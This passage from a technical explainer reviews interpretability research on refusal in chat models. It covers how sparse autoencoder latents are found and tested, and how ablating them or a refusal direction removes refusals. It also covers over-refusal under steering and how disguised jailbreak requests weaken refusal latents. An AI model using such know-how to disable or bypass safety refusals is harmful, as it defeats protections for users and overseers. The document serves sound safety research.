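| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The square of the cosine is the share of the refusal direction r's squared length that the fit captures, so a cosine of 0.51 means that 64 latents capture about a quarter of it. This is better than chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would reach a cosine of only about 0.17, but it is still far from a short, readable explanation of refusal.

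Galichin and colleagues found that, despite the poor fit, ablating the rebuilt direction at every layer reduced the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from nearly 100% to about 10%. Ablating r itself had the same effect. Adding the rebuilt direction to the activations for harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time. When they rebuilt the direction from the 64 latents chosen on the base model, about 70% of responses to harmful prompts stayed safe after ablation, and adding the direction caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

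A direction that captures only a quarter of r can have the same effect as r if much of r is irrelevant to refusing. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so they probably differed in wording and subject as well as harm, and a difference in means includes all of these differences. A low cosine is therefore a reason to run an intervention before rejecting an SAE.

All the latents came from the same base SAE, but only five of the 64 chosen on the chat model were also among the 64 chosen on the base model. This small overlap is better evidence for feature drift than the two ratios. At the end of harmful prompts, the chat model seems to use directions that the base model uses elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the base model received the prompts without a chat template and the target was always the chat model's refusal direction.

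Joad and colleagues report much higher similarities. They computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and compared it with a direction built from SAE latents. The average cosines ranged from 0.85 for requests with safety concerns to 0.97 for questions that treat the model as a person. Because the two studies measured different things, the gap between these figures and the 0.51 above does not show that a chat SAE captures refusal almost completely and a base SAE captures little of it.

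For each prompt, Joad and colleagues took the latents most associated with refusal, multiplied each decoder direction by the latent's strength on that prompt, and summed the results, without fitting any weights. They then averaged the cosine between this sum and the refusal direction over the prompts. Their weights, like those of Galichin and colleagues, could not be negative. For the same latents and target, fitted weights always give a cosine at least as high as unfitted ones, so the lack of fitting can't explain why Joad and colleagues got a higher cosine. The difference must come from the latents or the target.

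The SAEs are one possible cause. Joad and colleagues say theirs were trained on chat models, while Galichin and colleagues used base SAEs. The number of latents could also matter. Joad and colleagues used 10 latents per category for steering and 1,000 for measuring overlap between categories, but they don't state how many they kept for the cosines, and their table doesn't name the model.

They also selected latents differently, by how much more often each fired on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. This measure ignores how strongly a latent fires and leaves out prompts on which the model made a mistake. Finally, each of their refusal directions covered one category, whereas Galichin and colleagues drew harmful prompts from four datasets. A direction that averages over them may take more latents to rebuild.

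Applying both procedures to the same model and prompts, with a base SAE and a chat SAE, would separate these causes. For now, the Qwen experiment is better evidence of the effect of training text, because its two main SAEs differed only in the text they were trained on. The gap between 0.51 and 0.97 is not a valid estimate of how much a chat SAE improves on a base SAE.

### Fine-tuning on conversations

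Instead of training a chat SAE from scratch, one can start with a finished base SAE and continue training it on the chat model. In the Mistral experiment, the researchers did this with only 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the original training. They kept the outliers that had caused trouble before:

| SAE applied to the Mistral chat model | L0 | Unexplained variance | Delta loss |
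| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 67.8% | 0.14 |
| Base SAE after fine-tuning | 86 | 34.6% | 0.11 |
| Chat SAE trained from scratch | 101 | 30.6% | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning the base model's SAE solved the outlier problem, and the resulting SAE nearly matched the one trained from scratch, with fewer active latents. Because the fine-tuning text still came from the Pile, this adapted the SAE to the chat model's activations without training it on conversations. The researchers did not test whether it had gained a refusal latent.

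For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues changed both the model and the text by fine-tuning the chat SAEs on conversations in which Gemma generated the replies. They took only the user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The original replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many models, which may refuse differently from Gemma.

McDougall and colleagues report that starting from the base SAE made training converge faster and kept the number of active latents more stable. This initialisation also lets researchers compare the two SAEs latent by latent. For example, if latent 500 fires on descriptions of crime in the base model, a researcher can check whether latent 500 in the chat SAE still has a similar decoder direction and whether it now fires on requests for help with crime. These checks are needed because fine-tuning can change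 a latent's meaning even though its number stays the same.

Fine-tuning also can't add latents. If the base dictionary has no latent for harmful requests, training has to convert an existing one, and a short run may contain too few examples for that. If conversations average 500 tokens and one in 100 contains a refusal, five million tokens include only about 100 refusals. Adding more harmful requests to the training text would help, though too many could make the SAE worse on other text.

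It isn't clear how well the Gemma Scope 2 chat SAEs represent refusal. McDougall and colleagues ran most of their evaluations on pre-training text, which provides little evidence about activations at the end of a harmful request. Their training method addresses the problem found in the Qwen experiment, but someone using these SAEs should still compare r_SAE with r.

### Reusing, fine-tuning or training anew

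It makes sense to test an existing SAE before training another. With a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts in the chat model's template, a researcher can calculate r, compare it with r_SAE, and count how many latents are needed for a close match. The comparison should use different prompts from those used to choose the latents. If r_SAE is a poor match, ablating it will show whether it still captures the part of r that controls refusal.

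Reusing a base SAE is reasonable if it passes this test. It is also the natural choice for studying what post-training changed, because the same dictionary can describe both models.

When several public SAEs are available, the text they were trained on deserves at least as much attention as the exact model they were trained on. The Qwen result suggests that a base SAE trained on conversations could be more useful for studying refusal than a chat SAE trained on web pages.

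Fine-tuning is probably the best option when a base SAE reconstructs most activations well but represents refusal poorly. The training text should include harmful requests, the chat model's own refusals, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to help the SAE separate harm from mere mentions of it. It should also include some general text to preserve the other latents. For Gemma 3, a researcher could start with the published chat SAEs and fine-tune them further on refusals.

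Training an SAE from scratch is worth the compute when no SAE exists for the right layer, when the available dictionary is too narrow, or when the base and chat models have diverged as much as the two versions of the original Gemma 2B. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* describes how to transfer a smaller model's SAE weights to a larger model, using a linear mapping plus a constant between the two models' residual streams. Starting from the transferred weights can halve the compute needed to train an SAE on the larger model.

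## Finding refusal latents and testing them

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so one SAE per layer with 65,000 latents gives about 1.7 million candidates. Steering with each one and judging the replies would take too long, so researchers rank latents by a quickly computed score and test only the top few. The two usual approaches, according to *Qwen-Scope*, are comparing activations between two sets of examples and using machine-written labels. Refusal researchers also rank latents by their similarity to the refusal direction or by gradients. These scores often produce different rankings, and a latent near the top of one may have little effect on refusal.

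### Comparing activations

The simplest score is Δ_i, the latent's mean strength on harmful prompts minus its mean strength on harmless ones. The result depends on how the researcher combines the latent's strengths across the tokens of a prompt. Yeo and colleagues took each latent's highest strength in the prompt, because averaging over all the tokens worked much worse. That makes sense if a harm latent fires only on the word "bomb", since averaging over a 50-token prompt would divide its strength by 50.

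A few strong activations can dominate this score. Suppose latent A fires at strength 50 on 10% of harmful prompts and never on harmless ones, while latent B fires at strength 2 on 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. A scores 5 and B scores 1.8, although B separates the two kinds of prompt much better.

The firing-rate score of Joad and colleagues avoids this by ignoring strength:

score_i = share of refused harmful prompts on which latent i fires − share of answered harmless prompts on which it fires

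Now A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.9. But a latent that fires at strength 20 on every harmful prompt and at 0.1 on every harmless one scores zero.

If the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, neither score can distinguish a latent that detects harmful content from one that drives refusal, because both could score perfectly. The firing-rate score has this problem because it uses only harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers. Telling the two latents apart also requires harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

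High-scoring latents aren't necessarily the best ones for steering either. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) took the 100 top-ranked latents for several tasks in Gemma 2 2B. They kept the first 50 and replaced the rest with latents from ranks 51 to 150, using 32 random draws. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100. The tasks involved sentiment, toxicity and conflicting knowledge rather than refusal. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to feature splitting, which can leave an effective latent far down the ranking.

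*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. If two coordinates are always equal on natural prompts and an output depends only on the second, the first correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone does nothing. No number of natural prompts would reveal this because the coordinates never differ on them, but steering and ablation create activations in which they do differ.

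Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem by having Gemma 2 9B complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first by a statistical importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

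### The refusal direction and gradients

Another way to rank latents is by how closely their decoder directions match the refusal direction r:

cosine_i = (d_i · r) ÷ (‖d_i‖ ‖r‖)

A latent with a high cosine similarity to r adds to the refusal signal whenever it fires, but the cosine doesn't show when the latent fires, or whether it fires at all. The cosine can also miss relevant latents in early layers. For example, a latent that represents weapons may be orthogonal to r and still cause a refusal, because later layers use it to produce the refusal signal.

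Cosine similarity also separates harm latents from refusal latents poorly. In one test by Yeo and colleagues, it averaged 0.23 for the latents they classed as refusal and 0.19 for those they classed as harm. Both groups came from a pool chosen for high cosine similarity, which probably narrowed the gap.

*Activation patching* measures an effect directly. A researcher runs the model on a harmful request, such as one for the steps to build a bomb, and replaces part of its internal activity with the activity from a harmless request, such as one for the steps to bake a cake. If the output moves towards an answer, that part of the activity matters for refusal. Yeo and colleagues measured the movement at the first token of the reply, for example as:

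m = P("Here") − P("I")

An answer might begin "Here are the steps", and a refusal "I am sorry".

Patching every latent separately would require a run of the model for each one. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect_i ≈ (f_i on the harmless request − f_i on the harmful request) × slope of m with respect to f_i

This estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the latent's strength, which fails when refusal is saturated. Suppose a latent has strength 8 on the harmful request and 0 on the harmless one. m is −1 at any strength above 4, and it rises steadily to 0 as the strength falls from 4 to 0. Patching the latent from 8 to 0 raises m by 1, but the slope at strength 8 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Yeo and colleagues used *integrated gradients*, which averages the slope at several points between the two values.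 The average slope over the whole path is −1/8, and multiplying it by the change of −8 gives the correct effect of 1.

Patching also needs two requests of about the same length, so that the tokens line up. Yeo and colleagues met this requirement by running the same harmful request twice. They ablated the refusal direction in the second run and used that run in place of the harmless request. The estimates therefore depend on having found a good refusal direction.

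The main weakness of attribution patching for finding refusal latents is that it relies on a single token, whereas a refusal takes many. A reply that begins with "I" may be a refusal, but it could also continue "I would start by". On Gemma, attribution patching alone often selected latents for things like creativity and programming syntax.

The *refusal gradient* replaces the first token with the refusal signal inside the model. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi measured the signal s as the projection of a later layer's activation onto r, at the last token of the prompt template. They then calculated how s would change with the activation at each token t of an early layer:

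g_t = gradient of s with respect to the early activation at token t

score_i = g_1 · d_i + g_2 · d_i + …

The score estimates how much s would rise if a small amount of latent i were added at every token. A latent can score highly without being active. Suppose latent A has a slope of 0.5 and a strength of 0 on some prompt, while latent B has a slope of 0.1 and a strength of 20. The refusal gradient ranks A first because adding it would have the larger effect. Attribution patching that replaces each latent's strength with zero gives A no effect and B an effect of −2, because only B contributes to the signal. The refusal gradient is therefore suited to finding possible triggers, while attribution patching is suited to explaining a refusal that has already happened.

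Gradients predict the effects of interventions much better than correlations do, at least when the intervention is small. Guo and colleagues ablated single latents in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Gradients predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of the ablations that had one, compared with 17–35% for linear probes fitted to each latent. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no effect for latents that fired only earlier. The comparison counted predictions of zero as wrong, which lowered the probes' scores. Searching for refusal latents only at the end of the prompt would also miss any that fire only earlier.

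The gradient estimates became unreliable for strong steering. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a latent's maximum observed activation, most effects differed from the estimate by more than half. None of their eleven tasks involved refusal, where a straight-line estimate could be worse because refusal behaves somewhat like a threshold.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that a latent with a causal effect can rank below latents that only correlate with refusal. It compared refusals with wrong answers using three correlational rankings of an SAE's latents. The top latents represented a polite, official tone: hedges, apologies, first-person phrases and the usual opening of a refusal. Only the latent for the opening word had a causal effect, and it came fourth in the ranking by how well each latent separated refusals from wrong answers.

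### Comparing the methods on refusal

Yeo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B: activation difference, cosine similarity, attribution patching, and a combination of the last two. They suppressed the chosen latents and measured how often the models complied with 100 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks. They treated ablating the refusal direction as the upper limit on what suppressing latents could achieve.

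Combining cosine similarity with attribution patching was the most effective method overall. Cosine similarity alone worked well on Llama but poorly on Gemma, where it probably favoured latents from the layer that supplied the refusal direction. Attribution patching alone did poorly because it focused on the first token.

The combined method first keeps the few latents in each layer with the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction, then ranks those by attribution patching. The first step removes latents that affect the opening word for reasons unrelated to refusal. Selecting within each layer keeps some early-layer latents that a single ranking across all layers would drop. The second step removes latents that align with the refusal direction but have little effect on the model's output for the prompt.

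These results are weak evidence of how the chosen latents would perform on new requests, because Yeo and colleagues chose them on the evaluation prompts. They did this deliberately because they wanted to explain refusals rather than build a general tool. They also computed the refusal direction from those prompts. Methods that use attribution patching could select different latents for each prompt, whereas the cosine ranking is the same for every prompt. That could explain some of the combination's advantage, though attribution patching on its own still performed poorly.

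Yeo and colleagues also checked what the interventions did to ordinary abilities. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ARC contains science questions. The last two columns give the loss when predicting text from the Pile, where lower is better:

| Intervention | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Llama | ARC, Gemma | ARC, Llama | Loss, Gemma | Loss, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
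| None | 62.2% | 83.7% | 73.7% | 81.7% | 2.85 | 1.84 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 59.8% | 84.4% | 69.4% | 81.1% | 2.94 | 1.87 |
| Activation difference | 23.2% | 82.8% | 63.1% | 78.9% | 4.32 | 2.00 |
| Cosine | 57.6% | 84.3% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 2.94 | 1.99 |
| Attribution patching | 60.0% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 79.2% | 2.92 | 1.98 |
| Cosine and attribution patching | 60.1% | 84.2% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 2.89 | 1.96 |

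Suppressing the latents with the largest activation differences severely impaired Gemma's ability to do mathematics, so a drop in refusals after that intervention could mean only that the model had stopped working. Selecting latents by attribution patching alone did as little damage as combining the two methods, but it also removed fewer refusals. Side effects are only comparable between interventions that change refusal by similar amounts.

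### A strategy for hugging a person

Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered the hugging prompt from Lee, Breck and Arditi's sprint with advice on reading the context and respecting cultural norms.

The researchers compared the refusal gradient at layer 5 with the SAE's decoder directions, and a few latents clearly stood out. The top three were for sexual content, sexual violence and domination, followed by latents for pursuit and military action. The five lowest-ranked latents, which would lower the refusal signal, included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings, so the gradient had separated harmful readings of a hug from friendly ones.

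Gradients only predict a latent's effect, so the researchers tested the latents by steering. They added the sexual-content latent to every token of the prompt, at its maximum activation on Neuronpedia, but did not steer while the model wrote its reply. The model then refused, citing sexually explicit content. The sexual-violence latent produced a refusal that included a domestic violence hotline, and the domination latent produced one that described hugging without consent as assault.

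For comparison, they steered with the refusal direction itself. The model again refused, but gave more general reasons, such as consent and cultural differences. This suggests that the latents changed how the model interpreted the request as well as whether it refused, though the stated reasons may have been made up afterwards.

The effect on the refusal signal doesn't depend on the model's explanation. The signal peaked when the steering strength was close to the latents' usual maximum, and randomly chosen latents changed it less. Still, adding a latent at full strength to every token activates it much more than a natural prompt would, since a sexual-content latent would normally fire on only some of the words.

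The researchers used only three hand-picked prompts and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. For one latent on the prompt about bacteria, they raised the steering strength to 1.5 times the maximum. Summing the gradient over all tokens also hid which words mattered. Prompts that the model already refuses would be a more direct test, but Lee, Breck and Arditi suspect that the refusal signal is saturated on those prompts, which would leave little gradient to measure.

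### What a causal test needs

Changing any part of a model's activity can change its reply, so the effect of suppressing chosen latents should be compared with the effect of suppressing random ones. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed harm latents in Llama, the activity of the refusal latents fell by 51%. Suppressing a random set 100 times as large lowered it by 19%. In Gemma, the figures were 48% and 5%. The random set had to be large because only a tiny share of latents are active on any one token, and multiplying an inactive latent by any number leaves it at zero. A small random set would probably have changed nothing, which would have made any effect of the harm latents look impressive.

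Joad and colleagues used two controls for steering, random directions in the residual stream and random latents equal in number to the chosen ones. The random latents had a much weaker and less regular effect on refusal. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also used controls that fire as often as the latent under test, which rules out firing frequency as the explanation.

The controls should also disturb the activations by as much as the intervention being tested. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*) suppressed three latents together in Qwen3-1.7B, which were connected with how the model talks about itself and philosophy. The model's recipes kept their layout but sometimes listed meaningless codes instead of ingredients. This kind of damage appeared in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed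 the activations equally. The random directions still reduced the variety of words in the replies by about a third.

Suppressing any one of those three latents at the same strength left the recipes intact. Testing refusal latents one at a time could therefore miss the side effects of ablating them together, so researchers have to test the whole group.

The most obvious side effect of interventions that increase refusal is over-refusal. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with latents from a general safety category and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The steered model refused all 200, so testing only on harmful prompts would have shown a perfect refusal rate and missed the over-refusal.

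*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict side effects from a latent's properties before anyone steers with it. These predictions could help researchers choose which latents to test, but they would still need to measure the side effects.

Many studies detect refusals by looking for stock phrases. In their study of the Qwen3 chat models, He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from their list. This method can misclassify a helpful answer that happens to contain such a phrase. A bigger problem for ablation experiments is that it counts gibberish as a successful removal of refusal, so these experiments need a judge that can recognise gibberish.

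When Yeo and colleagues suppressed latents too strongly, some of Llama's replies were incoherent or didn't address the request. One reply to a harmful request just repeated the word "the". Another gave generic advice on starting a small business in answer to a question about an illegal one. Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, often flagged nonsensical replies as unsafe, so they switched to the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether a reply does what the harmful request asked.

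Simple checks for incoherence can fail too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a detector that flags very short replies and words repeated many times in a row. For one latent in Qwen, it flagged none of the steered replies because the model was repeating whole phrases, which the detector was not built to catch. Only 12 of 96 steered replies were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

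**Held-out prompts.** If a researcher tests enough latents, some can look effective by luck. Suppose a model samples its replies at random and refuses each of ten borderline prompts half the time. A researcher then steers it with 1,000 latents that have no effect. For each latent, the chance that the model refuses all ten prompts is about one in 1,000, so on average one latent will appear to cause refusal every time. Testing that latent on new prompts would show that it has no effect.

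*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used separate text for training the SAE, choosing the latents and testing them. Guo and colleagues also tested on held-out prompts. For every combination of model and task, latents chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on those prompts than latents chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes. In most cases, they also had larger effects than latents chosen by difference in means.

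Passing all these tests matters more than resembling the right concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found that up to 77% of the features recovered by a poor SAE were causally inert, compared with 9% for an excellent one. Some inert latents matched their feature's direction almost perfectly.

### Labels describe when a latent fires

Searching Neuronpedia for "refusal" is the quickest way to find a refusal latent, but it can miss some because the labels are based on activating text, which is evidence about a latent's causes and not its effects. For example, Yeo and colleagues found a refusal latent in Llama with a label about advertising and promotional content. A label can also be wrong about when the latent fires. Lee, Breck and Arditi found a latent with a label about protests and law enforcement that fired most strongly after words related to death.

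Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how well labels describe a latent's effect. They steered a model with the labelled latent and with two random ones, then asked a language model which of the three sets of output matched the label. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, ordinary labels led to the right choice in 49% of cases, compared with a third for guessing. Labels based on the output tokens that the latent promotes raised this to 57%, and combining both kinds of evidence raised it further.

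Interpreting a latent can require both the text that activates it and the words it promotes. For example, one latent fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which suggests that it represents war in a commercial sense, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two scores. They first multiplied a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the latent on a neutral prompt and looked at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens:

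output score = change in (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

In Gemma 2 2B, a latent that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it only made the model repeat "school", as if it were completing "primary school". Another latent had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Few latents scored highly on both. High input scores were common in the first half of the model, and high output scores in the last third.

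Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times better than in an earlier study. The improvement over their own unfiltered latents was smaller. On a scale from 0 to 2, the steering score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

An SAE whose latents are easy to label may still steer poorly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by interpretability and by steering performance. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so, ignoring ties, about 65% of SAE pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved by 52.5% over selection by output score, and the correlation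 with interpretability disappeared.

Even a steering test can give a misleading label if it uses only one strength. In Gemma 2 2B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a latent whose activating text suggested that it represented the model's disclaimers about being an AI. At one steering strength, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, while the share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The text was as varied as normal, so the model's output hadn't broken down. The disclaimer label described where the latent was active in ordinary use, but didn't cover the shift to "we".

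Choosing latents by their effect on the next token can miss some that matter for refusal. The sexual-content latent in the hugging example was in an early layer, where output scores are usually near zero, so a filter on output score would probably have discarded it. It affected refusal through later layers, which turned a harmful reading of the prompt into a refusal. For latents like this, the refusal signal and the refusal rate are better measures of effect than the words the latent directly promotes. Yeo and colleagues tested their latents by intervention before reading the activating text, so they did not choose which latents to test by how plausible their labels seemed.

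## What the latents show about refusal and jailbreaks

SAE studies suggest that a jailbroken model, at least Llama 3.1 8B, often detects the harm in a request but doesn't refuse. This conclusion depends on distinguishing latents that represent harm from those that represent refusal.

### Harm latents and refusal latents

To separate refusal latents from harm latents, Yeo and colleagues took seven categories of harmful request that the models refused more than 80% of the time, and listed the latents that most influenced refusal in each. Seven latents in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B appeared on all seven lists. They called these the refusal latents, since a general mechanism for refusing shouldn't depend on the topic, and called the other latents on the lists harm latents.

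They then suppressed either the harm latents or the refusal latents while holding the other group at its original values. Suppressing the refusal latents produced many more harmful answers than suppressing the harm latents, even in the category the harm latents came from. In Llama, suppressing the harm latents this way had very little effect. This fits the idea that harm latents act through refusal latents, because holding the refusal latents fixed blocks any effect that passes through them.

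When the refusal latents were free to change, suppressing the harm latents roughly halved the refusal latents' activity, a much larger drop than suppressing random sets of latents caused. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

This is causal evidence that the harm latents affect the refusal latents, but the mechanism is less certain. Yeo and colleagues suppressed each latent by multiplying its strength by −3, so a strength of 5 became −15, a value the SAE itself can never produce. They also chose all the latents from a pool whose decoder directions lie close to the refusal direction. Reversing such latents pushes the residual stream against the refusal direction, which could lower the refusal latents even if the model still detected the harm. Setting the harm latents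 to zero would be a cleaner test.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Yeo and colleagues looked only at harmful requests, while Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of non-compliance. Six concern safety or content policy. The other five cover requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, and over-refusal.

In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for two different kinds of request typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had an average similarity above 0.95. The safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for unclear or impossible requests.

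Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect on whether Gemma refused. At the main steering strength, it refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer. Differences between directions are hard to detect when the model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues describe a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

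The reason given for refusing did change with the steering direction. A language model classified 25 steered replies for each direction. With the direction for questions that treat Gemma as a person, every refusal cited the model's nature or inability to act. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. Most of the safety directions led to refusals about harm, law or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama, where safety was the most common reason under the direction for questions that treat the model as a person.

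Joad and colleagues ranked the SAE's latents for each kind of refusal by their firing-rate score, measured just before the reply began. A small core of latents ranked highly across the kinds of refusal, and their labels were about harmful requests, prohibited content and disinformation. Many other latents ranked highly for only one or a few kinds, such as latents connected with legal disclaimers or with replies like "I don't understand".

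A simple calculation shows how a core and a tail could produce both results. Suppose that each refusal direction is the sum of a shared core component c and its own tail component t, all of length 1 and at right angles:

r_1 = c + t_1

r_2 = c + t_2

cosine of r_1 and r_2 = 1 ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The two directions look quite different, but adding either one adds the same amount of the core component c. However, ablating r_1 removes only half of c. An average of 11 such directions has much weaker tails, so ablating the average removes 11/12 of c.

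Joad and colleagues' ablation results fit this picture fairly well. Ablating the direction for a single kind removed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals on a pool of refused prompts, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 81%. The mixed direction removed 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. One direction can therefore still control most refusals if it is computed from varied enough prompts. Joad and colleagues also write that ablating their main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on the pooled prompts.

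The evidence for the core itself is correlational. Each SAE steering direction averaged ten latents, so steering didn't test the core and the tail separately. Ten of the 11 kinds also shared one pool of harmless prompts, and a latent that happened to activate little on that pool would have had an advantage in all ten rankings. Several core latents received harm-related labels on one dataset and labels about the model's abilities on another, so they may represent something broader than refusal. Feature splitting could also make the latents appear to form a core and a tail.

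The Llama results need particular caution. Steering with the crime latents made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones, whereas a refusal mechanism should produce more refusals on harmful prompts. The apparent mismatch between the SAE and the Llama version may explain this.

### Redundant latents

Ablating a latent can fail to show that refusal depends on it if another latent takes over. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence of this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for a set of latents that, when ablated together, would turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The success rate was 70% in Llama, using 110 different latents in total, and 33% in Gemma, using 2,538. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active latents produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma,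 so the chosen latents did have a causal role.

Many of the ablated latents were already inactive. Prakash and colleagues counted 77 of these in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. Without these latents, the ablation worked on 372 prompts in Llama instead of about 600, and on 103 in Gemma instead of about 280. Ablating an inactive latent should change nothing, so these latents must have become active once the others were ablated.

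Suppose that a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 4. Latent A normally supplies a signal of 6. Latent B is silent while A is active, but supplies 6 if A is missing:

| Latents ablated | Refusal signal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | Refuses |
| A | 6 | Refuses |
| B | 6 | Refuses |
| A and B | 0 | Answers |

Anyone who ablated A and B separately would conclude that neither matters. Attribution patching towards zero would also assign B no effect, since B's activation doesn't change. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a latent is irrelevant. Researchers need to record which latents switch on after an ablation, and then ablate those as well.

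It is less clear that the silent latents are a backup system for refusal. In Llama, 74% of them switched on after the ablation, and about 97% of those fired on the token that marks the start of the text. Each token in these models receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so without an intervention, the activation at the start token is the same for every prompt. A latent firing there can't be responding to harm in the request. It could be firing because the ablation disturbed a token whose activation is abnormally large. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token for that reason.

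The silent latents could still influence refusal, because every later token can attend to the start token. When Prakash and colleagues amplified these latents at the start token in Gemma, the model described meditation as harmful, and with stronger amplification it refused to discuss it. In Llama, amplification only added stray uses of the word "no" to the replies. The start token also explains less of what happened in Gemma, where the latents activated on many different tokens.

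More than one set of latents can be ablated to suppress refusal. In Llama, Prakash and colleagues identified further latents related to the original set. Ablating only these new latents produced harmful answers on 330 of the 372 prompts.

Although these latents can control refusal, few of them made sense as parts of it. Some had labels about harm or violence, but most had labels about programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues also sorted Llama's latents by kind of harm, based on the prompts that activated them, then asked three people to do the same using the latents' descriptions and example texts. The two methods agreed in only 13% of cases.

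### The latent for the opening word

A latent can also control how a refusal begins without controlling whether the model refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, from November 2026, studied questions that Qwen3-1.7B couldn't answer, many about events after its training. The model sometimes gave a wrong answer and sometimes refused, nearly always with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". One latent that promoted the word "As" fired on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers.

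The experiment used 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Adding this latent's decoder direction only at the last token of the prompt, at a high enough strength, made the most likely first word a refusal opening in all 30 cases. But only about a third of the complete replies were refusals. In the rest, the model started as if to refuse and then answered. Forcing the reply to start with the same word, without changing the activations, led to about the same share of refusals.

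So the latent causally affects the first word, and the rest of the response seems to depend on how the model continues from that word. A latent for apologetic language fired on 97% of the refusals, but pushing along its direction never made the model open with an apology.

These refusals were for lack of knowledge, and safety refusals may be harder to abandon after the first word. The SAE was also trained on the base model's activations and explained only half the variance in the activations studied here. Still, the result is a reason for caution in jailbreak research, which often uses the first word as a proxy for the whole reply.

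### When a jailbreak succeeds

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) divides jailbreaks into wrappers, which embed the original request in a template, and rewriters, which paraphrase it. Yeo and colleagues studied both rephrased requests and requests with added text.

For the rephrased requests, they used a dataset of harmful prompts written to look harmless, about 70% of which worked on each model. GPT-4o turned them back into openly harmful requests. Gemma refused only 38% of the converted requests and Llama 42%, and Yeo and colleagues restricted the comparison to those. They measured how far each group of latents fell between the open version and the disguised one:

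| Result of the disguised request | Refusal latents, Gemma | Harm latents, Gemma | Refusal latents, Llama | Harm latents, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model answered | −73% | −49% | −40% | −10% |
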